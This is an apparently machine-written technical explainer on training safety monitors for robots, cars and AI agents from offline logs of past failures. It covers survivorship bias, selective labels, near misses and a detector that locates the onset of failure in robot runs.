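# Learning safety monitors from offline logs of past violations

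## Safety monitors, logs and what counts as a new failure

A safety monitor is a program that checks whether another system is unsafe, or about to become unsafe, while that system runs. Engineers attach monitors to driverless cars, drones and robot arms, and to language models and the software agents built on them. The monitor reads the system's sensor data, computations or planned actions, and raises a warning or blocks the next action when it detects a problem.

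Some monitors apply rules written by people. A rule for a car might compute the time left before it reaches the vehicle ahead at present speeds, and sound an alarm when that time falls below two seconds. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, a study of monitors for driverless cars, grant that such rules are fast and easy to interpret, but argue that each rule fits a particular pattern of conflict and misses trouble that builds up across several parts of the driving software. Engineers can instead build a learned monitor by fitting a statistical model to recorded examples of safe and unsafe operation. Sometimes they have little choice. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) notes that a machine-learning system may come with only samples and no written safety specification, so its monitor has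 to predict safety from the samples.

A rule misses hazards that nobody thought to write down, and a monitor that learns only from a fixed collection of past failures may miss hazards missing from that record. It is an open question how often such a monitor misses hazards, and the answer matters in practice.

### Three jobs for a monitor

Most learned monitors output a number at each time step, which Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a failure score in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. A higher score usually signals failure, though it need not be a probability. The alarm goes off at the first step where the score reaches a chosen threshold, and that step is the detection time. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images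 and a written instruction into robot movements. Cheng and colleagues' monitor reads the messages that pass between a car's perception, prediction, planning and control software. For software agents, *StepSafe* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the task, the access rules, a record of earlier steps and the action about to run, then returns "continue", "ask" or "stop".

A safety monitor's simplest job is to detect a violation under way, such as when a robot has dropped a cup or is pushing against a closed door. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) defines a failure detector as a function that takes the run so far and returns either "ok" or "failure".

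Predicting a violation is harder than detecting one, because the monitor has to raise an alarm while the run still looks mostly normal. Cheng and colleagues' car monitor estimates the risk of a collision within the next few seconds. Its median warning time was between 2.8 and 4.2 seconds across simulated highway and urban scenarios. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that prediction also needs different training examples from detection, because a monitor trained on footage from after the mistake learns what a failed run looks like, and a run that is about to fail may look different.

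A monitor can also be part of a safety filter, which changes the system's actions to prevent a violation. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes an ideal version that changes an action only if it would take the system out of the region where it can still stay safe. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, such a filter checks each proposed command and may replace it without raising an alarm. Engineers often build filters from control barrier functions, functions of the system's state that stay at or above zero on a safe set.

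Detection, prediction and filtering require different recorded data. Examples of violations are enough for detection. Prediction requires recordings of the period before each violation, with the time of the violation marked. Filtering requires information about what would have happened if the system had acted differently, which a recording of one course of events does not contain.

### The log and why it is fixed

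A run is one recorded episode of a system's operation from start to end. The log is the fixed set of runs that engineers use to train a monitor. Training is offline when engineers gather no new data during it.

The main reason to learn from existing logs is that collecting new violations is dangerous or expensive. Recording more collisions between robots and people, for example, would mean letting people get hit, and even failures that hurt nobody can damage the robot or the goods. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, on whom law and medical ethics forbid testing treatments just to find out which are fatal. Logs from real machines can also be very small. In the two real-robot benchmarks of *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a failure detector trains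 on 72 runs.

Simulation can supply some of the failures missing from the logs. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a simulator can stage crashes, or rare fog and snow, without risk to anyone, though engineers then have to show that the simulated data match real data closely enough. Cheng and colleagues use the monitor's errors to choose which simulated drives to run next. Their method is no longer offline training, and it requires a simulator that can produce the missing failures.

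### Violations, near misses and doomed states

A violation is a recorded event in which a stated safety condition was broken. The condition must be exact enough to compute. Cheng and colleagues define a violation as a collision involving the monitored car, beginning at the first frame that shows the collision. They label a frame as unsafe if a collision follows within a set horizon of *H* seconds, so a frame from slightly more than *H* seconds before a collision gets the same "safe" label as a frame from an uneventful drive.

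A near miss is a run that came close to a violation without ending in one. Aviation investigators have developed criteria for "close". The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) defines an accident by outcomes such as death, serious injury, structural damage or a missing aircraft. A serious incident requires only circumstances that indicate "a high probability of an accident". Hong Kong's accident investigators, the AAIA, assess that probability with two questions: whether the event could credibly have grown into an accident, and how many working defences remained. They classify the incident as serious if few or no defences remained, or if only luck prevented an accident.

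That procedure is sensible, but it still requires a judgement about something that did not happen. According to a working paper presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, accidents are more clearly defined than serious incidents, which countries classify at their own discretion, so some go uninvestigated. People who label near misses in robot logs face the same difficulty with much less guidance.

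A state is doomed if no violation has happened yet but no available action can prevent one. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. In their terms, the failure set *F* contains the states that count as failures, and the maximal safe set contains every state from which some control policy can keep the system out of *F* forever. If the system is deterministic, the doomed states are exactly those in neither set.

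When outcomes depend on chance, the definition needs a probability. Fatemi and colleagues call a patient's state a dead-end if a bad outcome follows with probability one regardless of later treatment. They assign a reward of −1 to reaching the bad outcome and 0 to everything else, so the expected total reward from every dead-end is −1 even under the best possible treatment.

Whether a state is doomed depends on which actions count as available. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests whether a state is recoverable by following one fixed backup policy for a set number of steps. A state that fails this test may not be doomed, since some other manoeuvre might have saved it. An alarm raised in a doomed state is correct but too late to prevent the violation, though it may limit the damage.

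### An example log

Suppose a company keeps a log of 100,000 runs by its warehouse robots. A violation ended 100 runs, a human stopped another 300, and the other 99,600 finished safely.

The 100 violations fall into 12 failure types, each defined by a shared cause or course. Collisions with shelving account for 50, dropped loads for 25, collisions with people for 12 and tipping over on a ramp for 5. The other eight types occurred once each.

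The base rate, the share of all runs in which a violation occurs, is 0.1% in this log. That figure is an uncertain measure of danger because nobody knows how many of the 300 stopped runs would have ended badly. It also suffers from survivorship bias if some violations never reached the log.

### Three degrees of novelty

Every failure after training is new in that it is not in the log, so how it differs from what the log contains is the important distinction.

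The mildest case is a new instance of a recorded failure type, such as a fifty-first collision with shelving in the same warehouse during the same sort of errand. The log already contains 50 examples for training the monitor. Engineers can estimate the monitor's performance by training it on a random subset of the recorded runs and testing it on the rest.

A recorded type of failure can also occur in a new task or place. For example, a robot might hit shelving again, but in a cold store it has never entered, where the floor, lighting and racking look different. The monitor has to detect the signs of an approaching collision without raising an alarm just because the surroundings are unfamiliar. *SAFE (2025)*, a detector trained on both successful and failed robot runs, is based on the objection that treating everything unfamiliar as a failure is too restrictive, because a general-purpose robot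 will often face tasks it hasn't seen before.

Researchers measure this kind of novelty by holding out whole tasks, but they differ in whether they use runs from those tasks to set alarm thresholds. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* sets its thresholds without them. *ReAP* (2026) trains on seven simulated tasks and tests on three others, but uses some runs from those three to set the thresholds. That makes the test easier, and a team that sends robots into a new building may have no such runs.

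Finally, some types of failure never appear in the log, such as a battery fire if none of the 100,000 runs had one. The monitor may still detect a new type if it shares some visible sign with a recorded one. *I-FailSense* (2025) trained a robot failure detector only on cases where the robot moved competently but did not follow its instruction. The detector then reached 89% accuracy on a dataset whose failures were about 85% control errors, a kind absent from its training. According to the paper, this worked because both kinds can be spotted by checking whether the movement fits the instruction. That check would not reveal a battery fire until quite late, because the robot's movement would still fit its instruction until then.

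How well a monitor recognises new failures may depend on what is new about them. It may do well on new instances of recorded types, worse on failures in new places, and badly on unrecorded types.

The boundaries between types are also partly a matter of choice. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) allows several definitions of an unseen failure. A developer may keep a fixed list of types, ask whether existing fixes would have dealt with the failure, or measure its similarity to past failures. Suppose one fix, a lower speed near obstacles, would have prevented the collisions with both shelving and people. Those 62 violations belong to two types on the company's list, but they could count as one under the test of existing fixes, in which case a collision with a person would not be a new failure.

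### Measuring a monitor

Suppose we test the monitor on nine runs, four of which end in a violation. Each run's score is the highest failure score that the monitor gives it at any moment. The runs with violations score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the safe runs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The alarm threshold is 0.5.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Share of runs with violations that raise an alarm | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |
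| False positive rate | Share of safe runs that raise an alarm | 1 of 5, or 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the true positive rate and the share of safe runs without an alarm | (0.75 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.775 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random run with a violation scores higher than a random safe run | 17 of 20 pairs, or 0.85 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four violations but raises the false positive rate to 0.40. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. An AUROC of 1 means that the scores separate safe and unsafe runs perfectly, while random scores would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, which matters when one vastly outnumbers the other (class imbalance). Both the true and false positive rates are needed because, as Bensalem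 and colleagues note, a monitor that warns about everything makes the system safe but useless.

Agia counts an alarm at any moment of a failed run as a true positive, so the true positive rate doesn't measure whether alarms come in time. Podolinsky and colleagues also compute an early true positive rate, which counts only alarms raised no later than the failure. If one of the three alarms in the example came after the failure, the ordinary rate would stay at 0.75 and the early rate would be 0.50.

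It also matters whether the rates are calculated over single moments or whole runs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, tested a monitor on a simulated car whose pedestrian detector sometimes failed. Their figures work out to a true positive rate of about 76% and a false positive rate of about 9% per image, which looks good. Over whole runs, however, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one false alarm in up to 220 frames was enough to end it.

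An average over all violations can also hide poor detection of rare types. In the warehouse log, a monitor that caught every violation of the four common types and none of the other eight would have a true positive rate of 92%, but it would miss two-thirds of the recorded failure types.

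## Which violations reach the log

A true positive rate counts only the violations in the log, and many violations never reach it. A violation becomes a training example only if someone or something notices it, the evidence survives, someone then reports it, an investigator establishes what happened, and the findings reach the engineers who train the monitor.

The losses multiply across filters. Suppose a collision with a person has a 90% chance of passing each of five filters, and a light scrape against a shelf has a 50% chance. If 100 of each occur, about 59 collisions and 3 scrapes reach the log. A monitor trained on that log would learn that scrapes are rare, even though they happened as often as collisions with people.

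Violations can be hard to notice. For *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) interviewed engineers about fifteen software system failures. Automatic alerts had caught nine, and people had found the other six. A violation that triggers no alert and has no witness is usually logged as a safe run. This is worse than leaving it out, because the monitor then learns that the states leading up to it were safe. Logs also cover only the times and conditions that someone recorded. *Log2NS* (Thimmisetty, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021), a study of firewall logs, treats this as a form of survivorship bias, since such logs contain few or no rare cases.

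### The planes that came back

The best-known example of survivorship bias is a story about American bombers in the Second World War. In the popular version, officers wanted to armour the parts of returning planes that had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the parts with the fewest, since planes hit there had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour, though his colleague W. Allen Wallis later recalled in a note that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

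The memoranda in Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980) are about estimating *q*, the chance that a plane survives a hit, without any data on the hits to lost planes. In the first example, 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return, 320 with no hits and 60 with between one and five. The 60 damaged planes survived all 102 of their hits, so someone who looked only at returning planes might conclude that hits are harmless. CNA (1980), the research centre that eventually published the memoranda, reports that analysts also used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

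He imagined that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which mark a plane without harming it. If a plane survives each real hit with probability *q*, then a share *q*² of the planes marked twice would have survived two real hits, a share *q*³ of those marked three times would have survived three, and so on. Dividing the number of planes that returned with two hits by *q*² therefore gives the number that dummy bullets would have marked twice. The enemy must have hit 80 planes in all, the 60 that returned damaged and the 20 that were lost, so:

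32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

Only one value between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation, *q* = 0.851. Each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. The same value shows how the missing planes divide up:

| Hits, if bullets were dummies | Planes that returned | Planes hit (inferred) | Planes lost (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
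| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 60 | 80 | 20 |

The answer depends on several assumptions. Every loss has to come from enemy fire, not engine trouble or empty fuel tanks. Surviving one hit must not make a plane more vulnerable to the next. The mission has to be large and typical enough that chance plays no part. Wald also needed to know that 400 planes had set out, because the right-hand side of the equation depends on that total.

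A later memorandum estimates the vulnerability of each part of the plane, again with invented data. This time 359 of 400 planes return, carrying 202 hits. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's area but took only 19.3% of the recorded hits. Wald assumed that bullets strike each part in proportion to its area, and calculated:

chance of surviving a hit on a part = *q* × (part's share of recorded hits ÷ part's share of area)

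With *q* at 0.85, a plane has a 0.61 chance of surviving a hit on an engine. The fuselage makes up 34.6% of the area and took 38.6% of the recorded hits, so the chance of surviving a hit there is 0.95.

Wald also showed that data from the returning planes alone could not have settled this. If all the hits on those planes are in one area, the enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. The returning planes would look the same either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires outside knowledge of where bullets land.

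If a log contains no battery fires, the batteries may be sound, or each fire may have destroyed the robot's recorder before it could upload the run. Comparing the number of runs started with the number uploaded would show how many runs are missing, but not how those runs ended.

### When only severe cases count

Reporting rules usually set a severity threshold, which makes the log smaller and can also change the apparent link between a cause and a failure. One such distortion is collider bias, which arises when inclusion in a dataset depends on something that both the suspected cause and the outcome influence.

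Road-safety researchers often have data only on severe crashes. To estimate the danger of drunk driving, they compare drivers who were responsible for a crash with drivers who were involved but blameless, and treat the blameless ones as a sample of ordinary traffic. Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues (2016), in *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology*, explain why this comparison underestimates the danger. Alcohol makes people drive faster, and speed makes crashes more severe. Blameless drivers in severe crashes are therefore likely to have been driving faster than ordinary traffic, and are more likely to have been drinking.

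A study of fatal crashes in France in 2011 found that alcohol multiplied a driver's odds of being responsible for the crash by 17.8, and cannabis by 1.65. Dufournet and colleagues argue that the alcohol figure is probably too low, because drivers over the alcohol limit in that year's fatal crashes were going about 14 km/h faster than others. The cannabis figure is probably about right, because cannabis had no clear effect on speed. But both speed estimates also come from fatal crashes, so they may have the same bias.

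In *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer*, Dufournet (2018) calculated how large selection bias could be. The true odds ratios were between one and five times higher or lower than the estimates. If a factor greatly reduced speed, it could even appear to make drivers more likely to cause a severe crash when it actually made them less likely to. The calculation used a simple causal model with parameters chosen in advance, so it doesn't measure the bias in any real database.

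A monitor's log usually includes safe runs as well as violations, but a severity threshold still distorts it. Suppose fast and slow warehouse robots make the same number of runs, and each group hits shelving 50 times. The bumper sensor registers 80% of the fast collisions and 20% of the slow ones. The log then contains 40 fast collisions and 10 slow ones, and the other 50 are recorded as safe runs. A monitor trained on this log would learn that fast robots are four times as likely to collide, even though both groups collided equally often.

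### Reports, investigations and publication

Public records of AI failures are also selective. Srivastava and Sah (2026) note in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* that one such record, the AI Incident Database, favours events that attract attention. It has no field for how much the system was doing without human control when it failed. To calculate failure rates from these incidents, researchers would also need to know how many systems were in use.

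Legal reporting rules also affect which violations are logged. In 2021 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been active within the 30 seconds before impact. In June 2025 it stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes if the only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. This change alone could cause a drop in reports after that date. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Data collected under rules like these cover harm that has already happened, so they would not include a car that stopped just short of a pedestrian.

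Aviation investigates its failures more thoroughly than most industries, but its records are uneven too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) combines 128 sources into a database of 279,485 events. It cites a paper presented to ICAO on 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023. An industry task force had already classified all 269, but only 57% had a published final report.

Accidents affected by that gap can still enter a dataset through a preliminary report or another database, but they may lack a reliable account of the cause. Without one, engineers cannot assign an accident to a failure type or mark when the trouble began. The gap is unlikely to be random, because the ICAO paper attributes it to countries that lack investigators or do not follow the international rules.

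Whether a less serious event is recorded depends more on people's willingness to report it. Kolomiiets cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece described fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers. In US commercial aviation, accidents help predict how many voluntary reports will follow, so a rise in reports may reflect greater alertness rather than greater danger. Databases also have their own entry criteria, and one large archive includes only aircraft with six or more seats, counting the crew's. Combining sources does not remove these differences. In Kolomiiets's database, for example, four sets of records from the US investigation board supply 60.8% of the source records.

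Publication is the last filter. Europe's central repository holds about 2.3 million aviation events, but the public cannot see the individual records. Sillito and Kutomi looked through 584 public reports of software failures to find fifteen with enough detail for their study. Most explained the cause and the repair, often because the company wanted to reassure its users. They left out how engineers had detected and investigated the failure, which is the most useful information for someone building a monitor.

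### Outcomes that nobody sees

A run can also reach the log without its outcome. When a worker stops a robot, the log contains everything up to that moment, but nobody knows what would have happened next. This is the problem of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes become known. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), machine-learning researchers formalised it in 2017, but a similar problem had long been known in medicine as verification bias. Doctors may need a definitive test to know for certain whether a patient has a disease, and they order it mostly for patients who already seem ill.

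Bail decisions are the usual example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that courts use risk tools to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. If a judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

The warehouse log has 300 runs of this kind, and anywhere from none to all of them might have ended in violations. Even if the log missed no other violations, the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 400, which is a base rate of 0.1% to 0.4%.

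Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes of stopped runs from similar runs that nobody stopped, but only if the log contains the reasons for stopping. Suppose a worker stopped a robot because of a grinding noise, but the log has no sound. The unstopped runs that look similar in the log may have been much safer than the one the worker stopped. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) classes such data as "missing not at random" and notes that statisticians can't adjust for an unrecorded factor.

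Recording every relevant factor would not necessarily solve the problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even then. In the warehouse, if workers stop every robot that takes a tall load up the ramp, the log contains no such run with a known ending, so there is nothing to compare the stopped runs with. This affects testing as well as training. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that a model's average error over all cases cannot be determined from such data without further assumptions.

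### How a monitor changes its own training data

Once a monitor is in use, the log also doesn't show how the runs it stops would have ended. Suppose 100 of next year's runs would end in collisions without the monitor, and it stops 80 of them. The log gains only 20 collisions, and engineers who want to retrain the monitor have to decide what to do with the runs it stopped.

Every simple way of handling the runs that the old monitor stopped has a drawback. If developers leave these runs out, the new monitor gets very few examples of the dangers that the old one detected best. If they label the runs as safe because nothing happened, the new monitor learns not to raise an alarm in cases where the old one was right to. If they label them all as violations, it learns to repeat the old monitor's false alarms.

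*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves how bad the first choice can be, using an example in which a model has one adjustable number, *θ*, between 0 and some maximum. We can think of the example as a bank whose loan applicants would all repay. The first group makes up 90% of applicants and the second 10%. A higher *θ* makes the model trust the second group more and the first group less.

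If the bank saw every outcome, the best *θ* would be 0, which treats the groups alike. But if it starts with any *θ* above 0, it lends only to the second group. All of those borrowers repay, so one round of retraining on their records pushes *θ* to its maximum, as far from the right answer as the model's settings allow. The bank is then as confident as it can be in rejecting 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

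This worst case was constructed for a proof, and a monitor's errors can run in the other direction. A bank sees no outcomes for the applicants it rejects, so it may keep rejecting them for no reason. If engineers leave the stopped runs out of the data, a monitor may instead start to miss hazards it used to catch.

Keeping the original log may not prevent this drift. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) studies the problem in demand forecasting. A shop that runs out of stock learns how much it sold but not how much customers wanted. If it bases its forecasts only on days when stock lasted, they are too low, so it orders too little and runs out again. In the paper's analysis, the forecasts drifted downwards even when training included older data.

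### What engineers can recover

One remedy is to make reporting less risky. Aviation has confidential reporting systems, such as the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Srivastava and Sah recommend recording near misses for AI systems too, including failures that someone caught before they took effect. They note that reporting systems in medical AI and content moderation are less standardised. Confidential reports can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had recorded, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people still choose what to report and nobody counts the events they leave out.

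Another remedy is to let a few flagged cases go ahead. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) propose this for lending in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*. Their algorithm occasionally approves an applicant it would normally reject, but only if the applicant's score is above a second, lower limit. As it learns, it adjusts that limit and how often it makes these exceptions. They prove that the method can correct biased estimates if the score distribution has a single peak. They also suggest cheaper trials, such as a small loan in place of a large one, though someone who repays a small loan might still default on a large one.

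A warehouse could let a random 5% of its least worrying flagged runs continue at walking pace. Suppose there are 200 such runs, ten continue and one of the ten hits a shelf. The best estimate is that 20 of the 200 would have hit a shelf, but with only ten trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 89. The slow speed adds more uncertainty, since a robot that is safe at walking pace may not be safe at full speed. The method also provides no data on runs below the lower limit. No responsible company would let a robot continue towards a person to find out whether the alarm was correct, so the outcomes of the most dangerous runs remain unknown.

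If engineers cannot find out whether the stopped runs would have ended in violations, they can calculate a monitor's true positive rate in the best and worst cases and report the range. Suppose a new monitor raises an alarm in 90 of the 100 recorded violations and, when given the data from the 300 stopped runs, in 200 of those. Its true positive rate on the recorded violations is 0.90. If only the 200 runs with alarms would have ended in violations, its rate over all violations would be 290 out of 300, or 0.97. If only the 100 runs without alarms would have, it would be 90 out of 200, or 0.45. Both figures are consistent with the log, so engineers would report a range of 0.45 to 0.97.

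Wald used ranges in the same way. In another example, he dropped the assumption that hits do not weaken a plane and supposed that each hit reduced the chance of surviving the next one by 10% to 20%. The chance of surviving the first hit was then between 0.844 and 0.974, and the chance of surviving five hits was between 0.094 and 0.149.

Ranges can also guide training. Valdrighi and colleagues use the real outcome wherever the bank made a loan. For each rejected applicant, they take a range for the probability of repayment and train the model against a pessimistic estimate of its error within that range. This limits how far the retrained model can be from the one that complete data would produce. In their lending simulations, the results came close to those of training on every outcome. The guarantee fails if a range leaves out the true probability, and a range from 0 to 1 always includes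 it but provides little information.

Extra evidence can narrow the range. If engineers recreated 200 of the 300 stopped runs in a reliable simulator and 50 ended in violations, the warehouse's total would be between 150 and 250, instead of between 100 and 400. The company can calculate this because it knows which 300 outcomes are missing.

Unreported violations are harder to bound, because nobody knows how many there are. Srivastava and Sah note that the range for an effect estimated from incident reports widens as the share of unreported incidents grows, but the analyst has to supply that share. Researchers can sometimes estimate it by checking how many events appear on two independent lists, since a small overlap suggests that both lists miss many events. Kolomiiets does not attempt this for aviation, because the databases that could have served as a second list are already part of the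 combined one. In the warehouse, unnoticed violations would be among the 99,600 runs logged as safe, and nobody can tell from the log alone how many there are.

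## Near misses and the moments before a failure

Even when a log includes a violation, it usually labels the whole run "failed" and rarely marks when the run became unsafe. An expert would have to search long recordings for the exact moment of each mistake, which *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes as expensive and hard to scale. But a monitor has to classify every moment of a run, so engineers have to turn the single label for each run into training labels for its individual moments.

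### Labelling a failed run

Suppose a warehouse robot picks up a box and drops it ten seconds later. Nothing is wrong for the first five seconds. The box starts to slip in second 6, and the robot could save it by stopping at any time up to the end of second 7. From second 8 the state is doomed, and in second 10 the box hits the floor. Someone who knew all this would label seconds 1 to 5 safe and seconds 6 to 10 unsafe. Engineers who know only that the run failed have five simple options:

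| Scheme | Labels for this run | Error the monitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the last state | Second 10 unsafe, the rest safe | A slipping box is safe |
| Mark the last *k* states (here *k* = 3) | Seconds 8–10 unsafe, the rest safe | A slipping box is safe while the robot can still save it |
| Mark the whole run | Every second unsafe | Ordinary driving with a box is unsafe |
| Let risk rise steadily | 0.1 in second 1, up to 1.0 in second 10 | Risk grows with time, and hardly changes when the slip begins |
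| Leave the run-up unlabelled | Second 10 unsafe, no label for the rest | No false lesson, but none about slipping either |

Marking only the last state produces a monitor that can detect a dropped box but can't predict one. Marking the last *k* states works well if *k* is right. The right value here is five, but a sudden slip might need two and a worn wheel might need fifty, and engineers usually choose one value for every run. Cheng and colleagues label car frames this way.

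Labelling the whole failed run "unsafe", as SAFE does, is less harmful than it looks, because safe runs also contain ordinary driving. If the log had equal numbers of ten-second safe runs and failed runs like this one, a third of its examples of ordinary driving would be labelled "unsafe". A monitor that learned these averages would score ordinary driving at about 0.33 and a slipping box at 1, which still separates them. With only a few dozen failed runs, however, the monitor may memorise irrelevant details of their early seconds, such as the aisle or the colour of the box.

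Labels that rise through a failed run, like those in ReAP, are a compromise, since later moments are more likely to be bad. They fit poorly when a robot makes its mistake early and then continues for a long time with an empty gripper. Leaving the moments before a failure unlabelled avoids false labels, but engineers then need another method to infer which of those moments were safe.

### How Hide-and-Seek finds the bad step

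*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* instead borrows from multiple instance learning, where one label covers a whole bag of examples and the algorithm has to work out which of them are responsible for it. It treats a failed run as a bag that contains at least one bad step. This assumption is much weaker than marking every step as bad, and it holds for the dropped box no matter when the slip began.

The detector is a small recurrent network, a type of network that processes a sequence in order. It reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1 at each step. Training adjusts the network to reduce two losses, or penalties. The first compares a failed run with a successful one:

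first loss = *m* − (highest score in the failed run) + (highest score in the successful run)

The second compares the early and late parts of a single failed run. It takes the step where the score rises most sharply as the onset of the failure:

second loss = *n* − (average score from the onset onwards) + (average score before the onset)

Each loss is set to zero if its formula gives a negative number. The margins *m* and *n* determine how far apart the scores should be. For one of the robot models, the researchers used margins of 1.0 and 0.5.

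Suppose the detector scores the ten seconds of the box run 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. The first loss is 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, so training pushes the failed run's peak up and the successful run's peak down. The sharpest rise is in second 6. Scores average 0.14 before then and 0.78 from then on. The gap of 0.64 is more than 0.5, so the second loss is zero.

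The estimated onset is unreliable until training has produced meaningful scores, so the first 50 of the 300 passes through the data use only the first loss, which compares the worst moments of failed and successful runs. With the robot model OpenVLA, the first loss alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.825, the second alone 0.579, and both together 0.843, so most of the benefit comes from the first loss.

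### Results on seen and unseen tasks

The researchers tested the detector on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-10 and VLABench, using ten tasks from each. They trained it on 210 runs from seven tasks, then tested it on 105 new runs from those tasks and 150 runs from the other three. They repeated this with three random splits of the tasks. They also used a real robot arm on two families of four tasks, one with cubes and one with kitchen objects, and held out one task from each. All the failures on the real arm were the robot's own mistakes, with no staged disturbances.

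The method for setting alarm thresholds uses the scores of successful runs and limits false alarms to a chosen rate if new runs resemble those. The limit is only approximate for unseen tasks, because the thresholds came only from seen ones. The results below are averages over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, which would be high for a robot in daily use.

The table gives balanced accuracy on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. The two comparison columns show versions of SAFE, one with targets that rise through each failed run and one with uniform labels.

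| Test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, rising targets | SAFE, uniform labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| LIBERO-10, π0 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.61 |
| VLABench, π0.5 | 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.48 |
| Real robot, cubes | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Real robot, kitchen | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.60 |

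Hide-and-Seek was the most accurate on unseen tasks in all five tests, but the rising-target version was more accurate on seen cube tasks. Hide-and-Seek's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.71 on the unseen VLABench tasks. The high scores on the real robot's unseen tasks come from only 40 test runs in each family.

The two versions of SAFE use different networks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The researchers isolated it in a separate experiment by keeping their own detector and settings but giving every step of a failed run the same label. Balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points with both OpenVLA and π0.

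To check whether the detector had found the right moments, the researchers had GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, watch videos of the failed runs and mark where each failure began. Four human raters agreed with its choices in 91% of their ratings. On average, GPT-5.2 placed the start of failure 40% of the way through OpenVLA's failed runs and 48% of the way through π0's, so uniform labels would have been wrong for nearly half of the steps. The detector's estimates averaged 42% and 47%. Averages can match even if individual runs do not, but training with GPT-5.2's onsets instead of the detector's gave similar accuracy in most of the tests.

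For the failures it caught, the detector raised its alarm before the marked onset on average, by 2% to 8% of the run's length. The rising-target version of SAFE was late in three of four settings, and on OpenVLA's unseen tasks it was late by 27% of the run. One would expect this delay from labels that treat later moments as riskier.

The scores can also help a robot choose its actions. When π0 sampled several possible actions at each decision and took the one with the lowest failure score, its success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

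These tests held out tasks but not types of failure. A robot can drop a carrot or a cube in much the same way, so good results on an unseen task do not show that the detector would recognise a type of failure that had not been recorded. According to the paper, the detector may also miss failures of perception, which its input from the robot's actions may not fully capture.

### Why a near miss is ambiguous

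Hide-and-Seek's first loss lowers the highest score in each successful run. The paper describes these high-scoring moments as false positives, such as a hesitation or an awkward pose from which the robot recovers. Some will be harmless, but others may be near misses, which the detector then learns to treat as safe because the run ended well.

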